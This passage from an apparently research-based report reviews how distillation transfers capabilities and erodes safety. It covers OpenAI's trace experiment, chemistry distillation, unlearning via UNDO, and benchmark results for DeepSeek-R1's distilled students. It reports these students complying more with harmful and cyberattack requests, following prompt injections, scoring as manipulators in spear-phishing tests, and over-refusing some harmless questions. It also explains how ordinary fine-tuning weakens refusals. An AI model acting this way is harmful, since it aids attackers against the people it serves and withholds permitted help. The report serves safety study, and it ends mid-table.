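| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 |

Comparing Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, with Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion, doesn't provide evidence about distillation. Meta chose the other three models to represent what was already publicly available and does not present any of them as Code World Model's teacher. The comparison may still indicate that most of the larger model's knowledge fits into a much smaller one.

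The table is more useful as a warning about recall tests such as WMDP. The model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest puzzles, and the model with the lowest score solved the most. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ranking, since only four puzzles separate first from last. None of the models fully broke into any of the ten practice machines in a separate test.

Refusal may also have affected the puzzle results. Meta observed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes offered general strategies without carrying them out, and Meta did not retrain the models to remove such behavior. A student that stopped doing this during distillation could solve more puzzles without having become more skilled.

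### OpenAI's experiment with exact traces

OpenAI ran a controlled comparison of what students learn from different versions of the same teacher's output, and published the result in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20, 2026, as part of its case for hiding its models' reasoning traces. Users of OpenAI's models see only a summary of the reasoning, and the company wanted to know how much more a student would learn from the exact trace.

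The most detailed account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The teacher, an "Astra-class" model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained students from one starting model, some on the summaries and others on the exact traces. It then gave them a little reinforcement learning and tested them on ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as programs used in web browsers.

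These are the scores when the students could use the most reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

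Exact traces produced better students on both tests, so even a teacher's harmless outputs can raise a student's hazardous ability.

The advantage depended on how long the students could reason. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the summary-trained student scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the trace-trained student. One plausible reason is that a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length and does badly when it has to stop early.

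The students began from the same model, so pretraining cannot explain the difference between them. But exact traces contain more worked reasoning than summaries, and probably more technical facts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the facts. Repeating it with the missing facts added to the summaries would help.

日本時事新聞's account also lacks several numbers that a reader would need to judge the size of the transfer. It gives no score for the starting model or for the teacher, so it is impossible to work out how much of the gap between them the students closed. Nor does it give the size of the student, the amount of training data or a margin of error. OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training procedures.

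This result is also in some tension with an academic one. Javaheri and colleagues found that, once students had gone through reinforcement learning, simple attacks using data that anyone could easily get from current commercial models improved their reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. In OpenAI's experiment, the advantage of exact traces persisted after reinforcement learning, growing from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench and shrinking from 11.8 to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and more of it might have closed the gap. Cybersecurity tasks may also depend more on details that a summary leaves out.

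Reinforcement learning added 29 points to the summary-trained student's score on SEC-bench Pro, more than twice what exact traces had added beforehand.

### Chemical reaction prediction

A chemistry study gives a clearer example of a small model gaining a technical skill it almost entirely lacked. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the main product of a reaction from its ingredients, a routine problem in designing medicines. They used about 50,000 reactions from US patents, held back 5,000 for testing, and counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded product. The study is evidence about technical skill, not weapons, because the models only predicted single reactions on paper, and the dataset does not record solvents, catalysts or reaction conditions.

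The main student was Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Training had three stages. First, Kimi K3 wrote an explanation for each of 40,000 training reactions, and the student trained on each explanation followed by the recorded products. Next, the student attempted each reaction eight times and trained on its correct attempts. Finally, it trained on pairs of its own answers, one right and one wrong, to make correct answers more likely.

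| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (starting checkpoint) | 1.2% |
| After training on the teacher's explanations | 31.0% |
| After training on its own correct answers | 38.9% |
| After training on pairs of its own answers | 42.8% |
| Kimi K3 (teacher) | 57.4% |

When Aneesh and colleagues gave the starting checkpoint worked examples, it usually produced an answer in the right form, but its accuracy stayed at 1% to 2%, so an unfamiliar answer format was not its only problem. More than half of its valid answers copied the starting material.

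The student's rise from 1.2% to 31.0% shows that it learned something new, but not all of it came from Kimi K3. The teacher was given the recorded product when it wrote each explanation, and the student then trained on that product as the answer. The gain therefore reflects both the explanations and 40,000 correct answers in the patent data.

The student beat its teacher, Kimi K3, on some types of reaction, which may be partly because it was familiar with the dataset. The patent records often omit the reagent that drives the reaction. Without it, Kimi K3 tended to predict that nothing would happen, while the student had been trained on many such incomplete records paired with their products.

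The starting checkpoint also mattered a lot. Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model, surpassed Kimi K3 after training on the same explanations, without any of the later stages. Because both students trained on the same text, the difference in their results presumably comes from differences between the starting models. The larger student also had a different pretraining recipe, so size alone may not explain the gap.

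The two later stages mostly made the smaller student more reliable. Aneesh and colleagues took nine answers per reaction from the student after the first stage and chose the most common one. On eight of the ten reaction types with enough test cases, the chosen answers did at least as well as single answers from the finished model. The student could already produce many of the correct answers after the first stage, which fits the pattern Kim and colleagues found in mathematics.

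The learned skill was also fragile: as the student became more accurate during training, it also became easier to talk out of a correct answer. Aneesh and colleagues returned the student's answers to it with feedback that did not depend on whether they were right, so the best response was to ignore the feedback. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, telling the student it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage and by 9.2 points after the last, which is 22% of the finished model's accuracy. Even a mild suggestion of a possible error lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

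Asking the student to reason for longer didn't help. Before distillation, Qwen3-8B reconsidered its work in every trace, using phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Only 11% of Kimi K3's explanations contained such a phrase, and after training on them, the student used one in 13% of its traces. Telling it to consider alternatives more than doubled how often it used these phrases but didn't improve its accuracy.

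That is a serious weakness for someone who can't check the chemistry independently. Questioning a correct answer may lead the model to switch to a wrong one, and asking it to think again won't reliably fix a mistake. But this weakness may not extend to every distilled model. The researchers had asked Kimi K3 for short explanations in a fixed format, and it already had the answers, so its explanations were unlikely to include false starts. R1's students trained on much longer traces in which R1 had to find the answer itself.

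### Distillation after unlearning

In the studies so far, the student starts with knowledge from its own pretraining. To isolate what the teacher passes on, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained students from randomly initialized weights in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

Unlearning means training a model to lose specific knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. Existing methods usually suppress the knowledge without erasing it. The model stops giving the right answers, but a few steps of fine-tuning on the relevant material can bring them back. Lee and colleagues therefore judged each model by how quickly it relearned the unwanted skill.

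The researchers' first experiments used harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. In one, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then treated Korean as the skill to remove. They also trained a comparison model on the English text alone. In another, the model had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

They then used the model that had never learned the unwanted skill as a teacher for two students. One was the original model, with the skill still in its weights, and the other started from scratch. Both learned to match the teacher's output probabilities almost perfectly, including on the unwanted material. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on that material, the original model relearned the skill quickly, while the student trained from scratch learned it about as slowly as the teacher did.

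Developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the dangerous material, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with teachers that had learned the skill and then had it suppressed. With each of the three unlearning methods they tried, a fresh student relearned the skill much more slowly than its teacher did. The teacher's weights still contained traces of the skill, but its outputs no longer showed it, and the student learned only from those outputs.

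In the arithmetic test, the fresh student resisted relearning less well when the teacher's suppression was weaker. The best suppression method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, while a weaker one left it with 62% and 6.8%.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It sets the student's starting weights to

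(1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the weights are unchanged, and when α and β are both 1, the student starts from pure noise. Larger values of α made the unwanted skill harder to relearn, but repairing the student took more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute.

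Lee and colleagues then applied UNDO to hazardous knowledge, using Google's Gemma-2-2B and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Across seven methods of restoring the knowledge, the resulting models were more resistant than models that had only gone through unlearning.

This test was less convincing than the Korean and arithmetic tests. The models lost an average of 4.88 points on MMLU, and some other methods offered a similar balance between keeping useful knowledge and resisting relearning. The researchers suspect that they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining. The WMDP student also began from shrunken Gemma weights, so the experiment did not test hazardous knowledge in a student trained from scratch.

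Distillation after unlearning can remove hidden knowledge that would make relearning faster, but someone who already has the dangerous material can still train the student on it. The method also depends on discarding or damaging the student's old weights. DeepSeek built its students on intact Qwen and Llama checkpoints, so unlearning in R1 would not have erased the knowledge already in them.

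## How safely the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 behave

DeepSeek's safety report on R1 doesn't cover the six small models distilled from it, so the evidence on them comes from outside researchers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model is the most informative of the six because its starting checkpoint, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned and had refusal behavior that distillation could weaken. In English-language tests, the distilled model helped with more harmful requests than its starting checkpoint did, although it resisted jailbreaks somewhat better.

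### The 70B student before and after distillation

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou and colleagues tested this student alongside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, R1, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, a proprietary reasoning model from OpenAI. They used four tests of harmful tasks:

- AirBench has 5,694 requests covering 314 kinds of risk, drawn from government regulations and company policies.
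- The MITRE test asks for help with 377 techniques from a standard catalogue of cyberattacks.
- The code-interpreter test has 500 requests for malicious code, addressed to a model that can run programs.
- The spear-phishing test has 200 conversations in which the model has instructions to trick another model, playing the victim, into giving up sensitive information or running malware.

GPT-4o judged the responses. On AirBench and the two cyberattack tests, a response counted as safe if nothing in it helped with the harmful request. A phishing conversation counted as safe only if the model never attempted the deception. These are the safety rates:

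| Model | AirBench | MITRE | Code interpreter | Spear phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (start) | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 70B student | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 0.0% |
| R1 (teacher) | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% |

The student scored below Llama on all four tests, but some of the drops are more convincing than others. It lost 27 points on the code-interpreter test and 7 points on AirBench, which has thousands of requests, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. The drop on MITRE comes to about 18 responses out of 377, which could be chance. The phishing test left almost no room for a decline, because Llama already attempted the deception in 96% of conversations.

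The student refused fewer harmful requests, but it did not become less cautious about everything. On the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, it fully or partly refused 5.2%, compared with 3.2% for Llama, a difference of only five questions. For example, when Zhou and colleagues asked it about Harry Potter's criminal history, it replied that it had no access to internal company information.

The student also behaved differently from R1. On MITRE it responded safely three times as often as R1, which suggests that some of Llama's safety training survived. On parts of the code-interpreter test, it was less safe than both R1 and the Llama checkpoint it started from. The student complied with 66% of requests for reflected attacks, which use the interpreter to attack other computers, compared with 33% for R1 and 19% for Llama. For social engineering, which means manipulating people, the student complied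 with 77% of requests, R1 with 59% and Llama with 41%. Imitating R1 would not by itself make a student less safe than R1, so the extra training probably weakened its refusals in some other way too.

R1 is also a poor teacher for testing whether safety carries over, because it scored below Llama on all of these tests. Even a perfect copy of R1 would have been less safe than the model DeepSeek started with. Testing whether strong safety behavior carries over would require a teacher that refuses about as reliably as o3-mini.

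The R1 in the table may be somewhat safer than the version used to train the distilled models. That version had not yet gone through the last round of reinforcement learning, which included 12,000 questions meant to make R1 less harmful.

### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the student did worse than Llama in all their safety tests, but their jailbreak results contradict this. On 810 prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as research for a book, the attack success rate was 82.1% for Llama, 74.6% for the student and 73.9% for R1. In some cases, reasoning models identified the danger in their reasoning and then gave a relatively safe answer. The student also did better than Llama on AirBench's hate and toxicity requests, scoring 11 points higher.

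Despite its reasoning, the student was more vulnerable than Llama to prompt injection, an attack that adds instructions meant to override the ones the model should follow. The attack success rate over 251 attempts rose from 25.1% for Llama to 39.0% for the student, close to R1's 40.2%. The whole increase came from direct injections, where the user types the hostile instructions. When the instructions were hidden in outside material the model had to read, Llama and the student both followed them 58.2% of the time.

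### More useful answers to harmful requests

A safety rate doesn't distinguish a vague unsafe answer from a detailed one. Zhou and colleagues therefore took the AirBench requests that both Llama and the student had answered unsafely, and scored the answers for helpfulness with two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a response. The student's unsafe answers generally scored higher than Llama's, and R1's scored higher than V3's. The reasoning models usually gave more detail and organized it better. Reward models may give high scores for those qualities even when the content is wrong, so the scores are weaker evidence than an expert review.

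The phishing test gives a more specific measure. An automated grader scored each model's skill as a manipulator from 0 to 5:

| Model | Persuasion | Rapport | Argumentation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (start) | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| Llama 70B student | 2.31 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.58 | 1.70 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| R1 (teacher) | 3.78 | 1.86 | 3.03 | 2.89 |

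The distilled model's score was about a quarter of the way from Llama's to R1's. Most of its gain over Llama was in building rapport, and its persuasion score barely changed. V3, which does not reason at length before answering, still outscored it. o3-mini averaged 0.15 because it almost always declined to take part. Llama 3.3 did the grading and another model played the victim, so nobody knows how well these scores would predict success against people.

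On AirBench, the student gave unsafe answers to 54% of requests instead of 47%, and those answers tended to be more useful to the person asking.

Judging only final answers also understates how much harmful information a response can contain. Zhou and colleagues evaluated the student model's reasoning traces separately and found them less safe than its answers on every test they checked. On AirBench, 46.0% of its answers were safe, compared with 40.4% of its traces. On the code-interpreter test, the figures were 43.2% and 35.0%. In one example, a user asked how to break into the United Nations' computer network. The model's trace included phishing and attacking a supplier as possible methods, followed by a reminder that this was illegal, and its final answer was a refusal. Anyone running an open-weight model can read the trace, so they would still see these suggestions.

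### DeepSeek's own tests and its filter

DeepSeek tested R1's safety with and without the filter that protects its own chat service, and published the evaluation in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The filter compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with 11 safety standards, and V3's verdict determines whether the service withdraws the response.

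| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, average of six public tests | 85.9% | 95.0% |
| Safe responses, HarmBench only | 35.0% | 89.3% |
| Unsafe responses, DeepSeek's own questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe responses, same questions with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% |

Without the filter, R1 was one of the less safe models in the comparison. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, GPT-4o gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time, V3 17.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10.7%. Jailbreaks widened the gap, raising the unsafe rate to 26.2% for Claude, 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. The figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies use, so they don't directly compare the underlying models.

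DeepSeek attributes R1's 35% score on HarmBench mainly to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. This makes the score less alarming than it looks. The judge also saw R1's reasoning trace. When DeepSeek hid the trace, the unfiltered score rose to 58%, so many of the failures came from the trace and not the final answer, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

The filter can also make the model itself look better than it is. DeepSeek says that R1 handles questions about illegal activity exceptionally well. With the filter, R1 gave unsafe responses to 6.6% of these questions, a lower rate than any other company's model in the comparison. Without the filter, its rate was 28.9%, the highest of all. Another drawback is that the filter raised the share of DeepSeek's own questions that R1 or the service rejected from 5.6% to 27.3%.

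Ordinary distillation cannot transfer any of this protection to a student, because the student learns from the teacher's text and the filter is separate software that acts after the teacher generates it. DeepSeek generated the distillation data from its own models, so responses withdrawn in the public chat service did not affect what the students learned. Someone collecting data through that service might record some of the filter's stock rejections, and a student could learn to imitate them. But that person would have to send the service harmful requests and keep its replies, and the student would still not have the keyword list or the reviewer.

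A developer can instead put a new filter around the student, as DeepSeek recommends to anyone building a service on R1. This helps only the developer's own users, because anyone who downloads an open-weight student can run it without the filter.

### Refusals with and without reasoning

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the 70B student again, measuring how much helpfulness and harmlessness it had lost. They also tested OpenThinker and s1.1, which other groups had made by fine-tuning instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on reasoning traces from R1. All of these students started from models that had safety training, so it is fair to compare each model before and after distillation.

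GPT-4o judged whether the models refused. The direct requests came from StrongREJECT and the jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. The last two columns measure helpfulness. IFEval tests whether models follow format instructions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

| Model | Refused direct requests | Refused jailbreaks | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6% | 19.5% | 89.8% | 70.5% |
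| R1's Llama 70B student | 89.2% | 28.3% | 76.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.0% | 13.3% | 77.3% | 67.1% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.0% | 5.8% | 54.2% | 58.1% |
| s1.1-32B | 49.4% | 4.9% | 37.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.2% | 10.7% | 67.8% | 54.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.3% | 12.5% | 34.2% | 39.0% |

DeepSeek's 70B Llama student kept most of its refusals of direct requests, while the other three models lost about half or more. The models differ in size, family and training data, so the table can't show which of these explains the difference. The Llama student, which researchers have studied most closely, may be an unusually mild case.

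The improvement against jailbreaks appeared again, at about 9 points. This gives some support to Zhou and colleagues' result, but it isn't independent confirmation because the same researchers helped create both sets of jailbreaks. The smaller OpenThinker model also improved slightly, and the two 32B models got worse.

The helpfulness scores fell too. The Llama student did about as well as before on MMLU-Pro but lost 13 points on IFEval. Zhao and colleagues found that it tended to concentrate on the content of a request and overlook the required format. In one case it planned a sensible answer but added the word "the", which broke the rule about how the answer should end. The change is hard to describe as a general increase in obedience, because the student complied more with harmful requests but followed harmless instructions less well.

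Zhao and colleagues then made the models answer without reasoning first by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker directly after the user's request.

| Model | Refused direct requests, with → without reasoning | Refused jailbreaks | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's Llama 70B student | 89.2% → 99.2% | 28.3% → 89.1% | 71.6% → 41.2% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.0% → 88.5% | 5.8% → 9.4% | 58.1% → 44.4% |
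| s1.1-32B | 49.4% → 64.8% | 4.9% → 11.2% | 43.8% → 48.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.3% → 79.8% | 12.5% → 14.1% | 39.0% → 16.0% |

Every model refused more when it answered without reasoning first. OpenThinker-32B regained most of the refusals of direct requests that it had lost in training, so training had not erased this behavior from its weights. On WildJailbreak, 80% of the Llama student's reasoning traces were unsafe, and 79% of those ended in an unsafe answer, compared with 43% of the safe traces.

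Skipping the reasoning is a poor remedy because it discards the ability that distillation was supposed to provide. Three of the four models lost a lot of accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model that refuses 89% of jailbreaks may also refuse many harmless requests.

### The whole series in Chinese

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six distilled models in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. Their benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognizes risky content, such as discrimination or infringement of people's rights, and risky questions to test whether it declines to answer when it should.

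Their comparison is seriously flawed because it treats instruction-tuned models as the starting points of all six students, while DeepSeek lists base models for five of them. Only the 70B row in the table below compares a student with its actual starting checkpoint. In every other row, the figure before the arrow belongs to a related model that received safety training the student never had. For example, the 14B student scored almost 10 points below Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the multiple-choice questions, but it may still have improved on the base model it came from.

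| Student | Multiple-choice accuracy, instruction-tuned model → student | Refused risky questions | Gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
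| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

These figures can still help someone choose between an R1 student and an ordinary assistant of similar size. The 14B and 32B students did worse than the ordinary assistants on all three measures. The smaller students gave fewer harmful answers than the ordinary assistants of similar size, and the 1.5B and 8B students were also better at recognizing risky content.

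Among the students, size affected recognition much more than refusal. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 54% for the smallest model to about 82% for the three largest. Refusal rates stayed between 55% and 63%, and the largest student had the lowest. The 1.5B model gave harmful answers most often and the 32B model least often.

The only true before-and-after comparison gave mixed results. After distillation, the 70B student recognized less of the risky content, but it refused slightly more questions and gave half as many harmful answers. It refused more questions that violated social values (81.2%, up from 72.2%) but fewer discriminatory ones (19.8%, down from 25.9%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese in pretraining and learned more of it from the many Chinese samples in DeepSeek's data. If so, the student's better Chinese could have hidden a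 loss of safety like the one in the English tests.

R1 seems to have been a safer teacher in Chinese than in English. Zhang and colleagues average the students' results both with and without R1's, and these averages imply that R1 refused about 68% of the risky questions, more than any of its students, and gave harmful answers to about 0.7%. But it scored only about 71% on the multiple-choice questions, below the four largest students, so a model's ability to recognize risky content is evidently a poor guide to how often it refuses.

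Zhang and colleagues then gave R1 and all six students further training on about 50,000 samples, which mixed safety examples with reasoning problems. For the students, average multiple-choice accuracy rose from 74.0% to 83.1% and refusals from 59.4% to 66.9%, while harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. All three averages were then better than those of the instruction-tuned models. (With R1 included, refusals rose by 8.4 points, not the 18.4 that the paper's text gives.)

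The training reduced reasoning ability only slightly, by at most 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on LiveCodeBench, and some models improved on GPQA. Refusals are therefore fairly easy to add to a model after distillation, at least for questions like these. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the models began refusing harmless questions or whether the safety gains held up against jailbreaks.

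### An audit of six kinds of behavior

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) examined six kinds of behavior: safety, toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgment, privacy, and handling questions about events after the model's training. They grouped reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by how developers had made them, and compared each group with ordinary instruction-tuned models.

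Their "distillation" group consists of four R1 students, the Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 14B models and the Llama 8B model. Their "supervised fine-tuning" group consists of three s1.1 models. A further group learned to reason through reinforcement learning. These are some of the averages for the models trained on traces:

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | s1.1 | R1 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity when continuing toxic text | 17.7% | 41.9% | 20.3% |
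| The same, with instructions to avoid toxicity | 13.5% | 40.9% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped responses, general jailbreak | 1.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1% | 25.7% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to make a harmless moral judgment | 0.5% | 82.7% | 32.0% |
| Personal data leaked after examples of declining | 22.4% | 82.7% | 5.1% |
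| Personal data leaked after examples of disclosing | 96.5% | 88.2% | 49.7% |
| Refusals to answer about events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 8.2% |

The R1 students were similar to the instruction-tuned models on toxicity and clearly better at protecting privacy. In the privacy test, the conversation contained people's email addresses and similar details, and the model was then asked to repeat one. After three examples of how to decline, the students leaked the information a quarter as often as the instruction-tuned models.

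Their other results were worse. They gave stereotyped responses more than twice as often under neutral instructions. They refused almost a third of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, yet rarely declined questions about events they could not know about, even though declining was the better response. On direct harmful requests, the safety rate was about 80% for the instruction-tuned models and 20% for the R1 students. The R1 students seem to have become worse at judging when to refuse, rather than uniformly more or less willing to answer.

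These differences do not show what distillation changed, because all four R1 students in the audit began as base models. The drop from 80% to 20% compares them with instruction-tuned models whose safety training they never received. The same problem applies to the students' better privacy results, which are also measured against models they did not start from. Kini and colleagues also use one average for the instruction-tuned models throughout, although the groups differ in size and model family.

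To explain the differences, Kini and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each model's responses had moved from those of an instruction-tuned model, but only for the 1.5B models. On moral questions, the divergence was about 410 for s1.1 and 27 for the R1 student, in line with s1.1's much worse results. On toxicity prompts, it was 474 for s1.1 and 357 for the R1 student, even though the R1 students as a group were hardly more toxic than the instruction-tuned models. A large divergence may be a useful warning, but it isn't enough to tell whether a model has changed for the worse. Reasoning traces are also long, so small differences at each token can add up to a large total.

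Kini and colleagues conclude that distillation preserves good behavior better than fine-tuning on reasoning traces does, but both groups of models they compare learned from R1 through sequence-level distillation. DeepSeek made its students entirely by fine-tuning, and the makers of s1.1 did the same, using about 1,000 solutions written by R1. Zhao and colleagues list s1.1 as a distilled model.

The two groups do differ, but the differences must have other causes. The s1.1 models began as instruction-tuned assistants, while the R1 students in the audit began as base models. DeepSeek also used 800 times as many samples, about a fifth of which covered general subjects. Any of these could explain why s1.1 did so much worse on toxicity and privacy. Because the s1.1 models started with safety training, their results are the audit's better evidence of what fine-tuning on R1's traces can do to an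 ordinary assistant. To compare the two recipes properly, researchers would have to train copies of the same instruction-tuned model on each dataset.

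## Why training on a teacher's outputs weakens refusal

After training on about 1,000 of R1's solutions, s1.1-32B refused 49% of direct harmful requests, compared with 95% for its starting checkpoint. The simplest explanation is that text about mathematics and code contains almost no refusals. Training changes a model's weights to make the given text more likely. If that text contains no refusals, the loss doesn't rise when the model stops refusing, so training doesn't counteract the change.

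Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by lowering the scores of the words that begin them. Each training step raises the score of the token that comes next in the text and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of starting its reply with "Sorry" when asked the harmless question about killing a Python process, and a 0.1% chance when given an algebra problem. Training on a helpful answer to the Python question pushes "Sorry" down 300 times as hard as training on the algebra answer. Algebra barely lowers the score of "Sorry" directly, so it has to weaken refusal through weights that the model also uses for harmful requests.

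*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this account. Harmless data weakened refusal most when it trained a model to answer harmless requests the model had initially refused. Ordinary harmless data weakened refusal only modestly.

### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

In other experiments, training on ordinary data greatly weakened refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models gave harmful answers before and after training.

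| Model | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

An OpenAI model wrote the answers in the Alpaca dataset, while people wrote those in Dolly. Training on either dataset weakened refusal, so refusal can weaken without a teacher model. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse. Refusal consistently weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others, so the measured loss depends partly on which requests a test contains.

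Later studies found the same problem with math and code, the subjects that dominate reasoning data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, substantially weakened refusal in a Gemma and a Llama model, though less than training on harmful examples did. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models on 5,000 code examples. The attack success rate on HarmBench rose by 17.5 points for Mistral-7B and 22.9 for Llama-3-8B. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a similar failure in a medical student model trained only on its teacher's safe answers, which included no refusals.

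The training method can matter more than the amount of data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after five passes over Alpaca examples:

| Training | Attack success rate | MMLU (general knowledge) |
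|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also damaged this model's general ability, lowering its MMLU score by 14 points. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less than 5 points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, so general damage can't fully explain the weaker refusal. A few unusually bad examples can't explain it either, because the attack success rate still exceeded 52% when Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples whose training updates conflicted least with safety.

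They then looked for the lost refusals inside the model by reading each layer's internal state as if it were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. When they replaced the final layer's state with the one from the safe model, 96.9% of the preference for refusal returned. The model computes its first word directly from this state, so replacing it comes close to replacing the answer, which makes the result weaker evidence than it sounds.

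A simpler test also suggests that the refusals had not disappeared. Forcing answers to begin with a fixed apology cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one fine-tuned Llama model, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another that had received more safety training. Almost any language model is likely to follow an apology with a refusal, so some of this effect may not come from surviving safety training.

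### The same data in two formats

Budathoki and colleagues found that the format of the training text can determine how much safety a student loses. Chat models receive requests wrapped in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The researchers distilled each student once on text with these markers and once on the same text without them.

They used three pairs of instruction-tuned models, in which an 8B Llama taught a 3B one, a 9B Gemma taught a 2B one, and a 7B Qwen taught a 3B one. Each student trained with LoRA for eight passes over 11,435 Dolly examples. All the tests used the chat format, as an ordinary user would. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests and JailbreakBench has 200. SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories of unsafe request, and HarmBench has 320 harmful behaviors, each tested with five wordings. These are the attack success rates:

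| Student | Format | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
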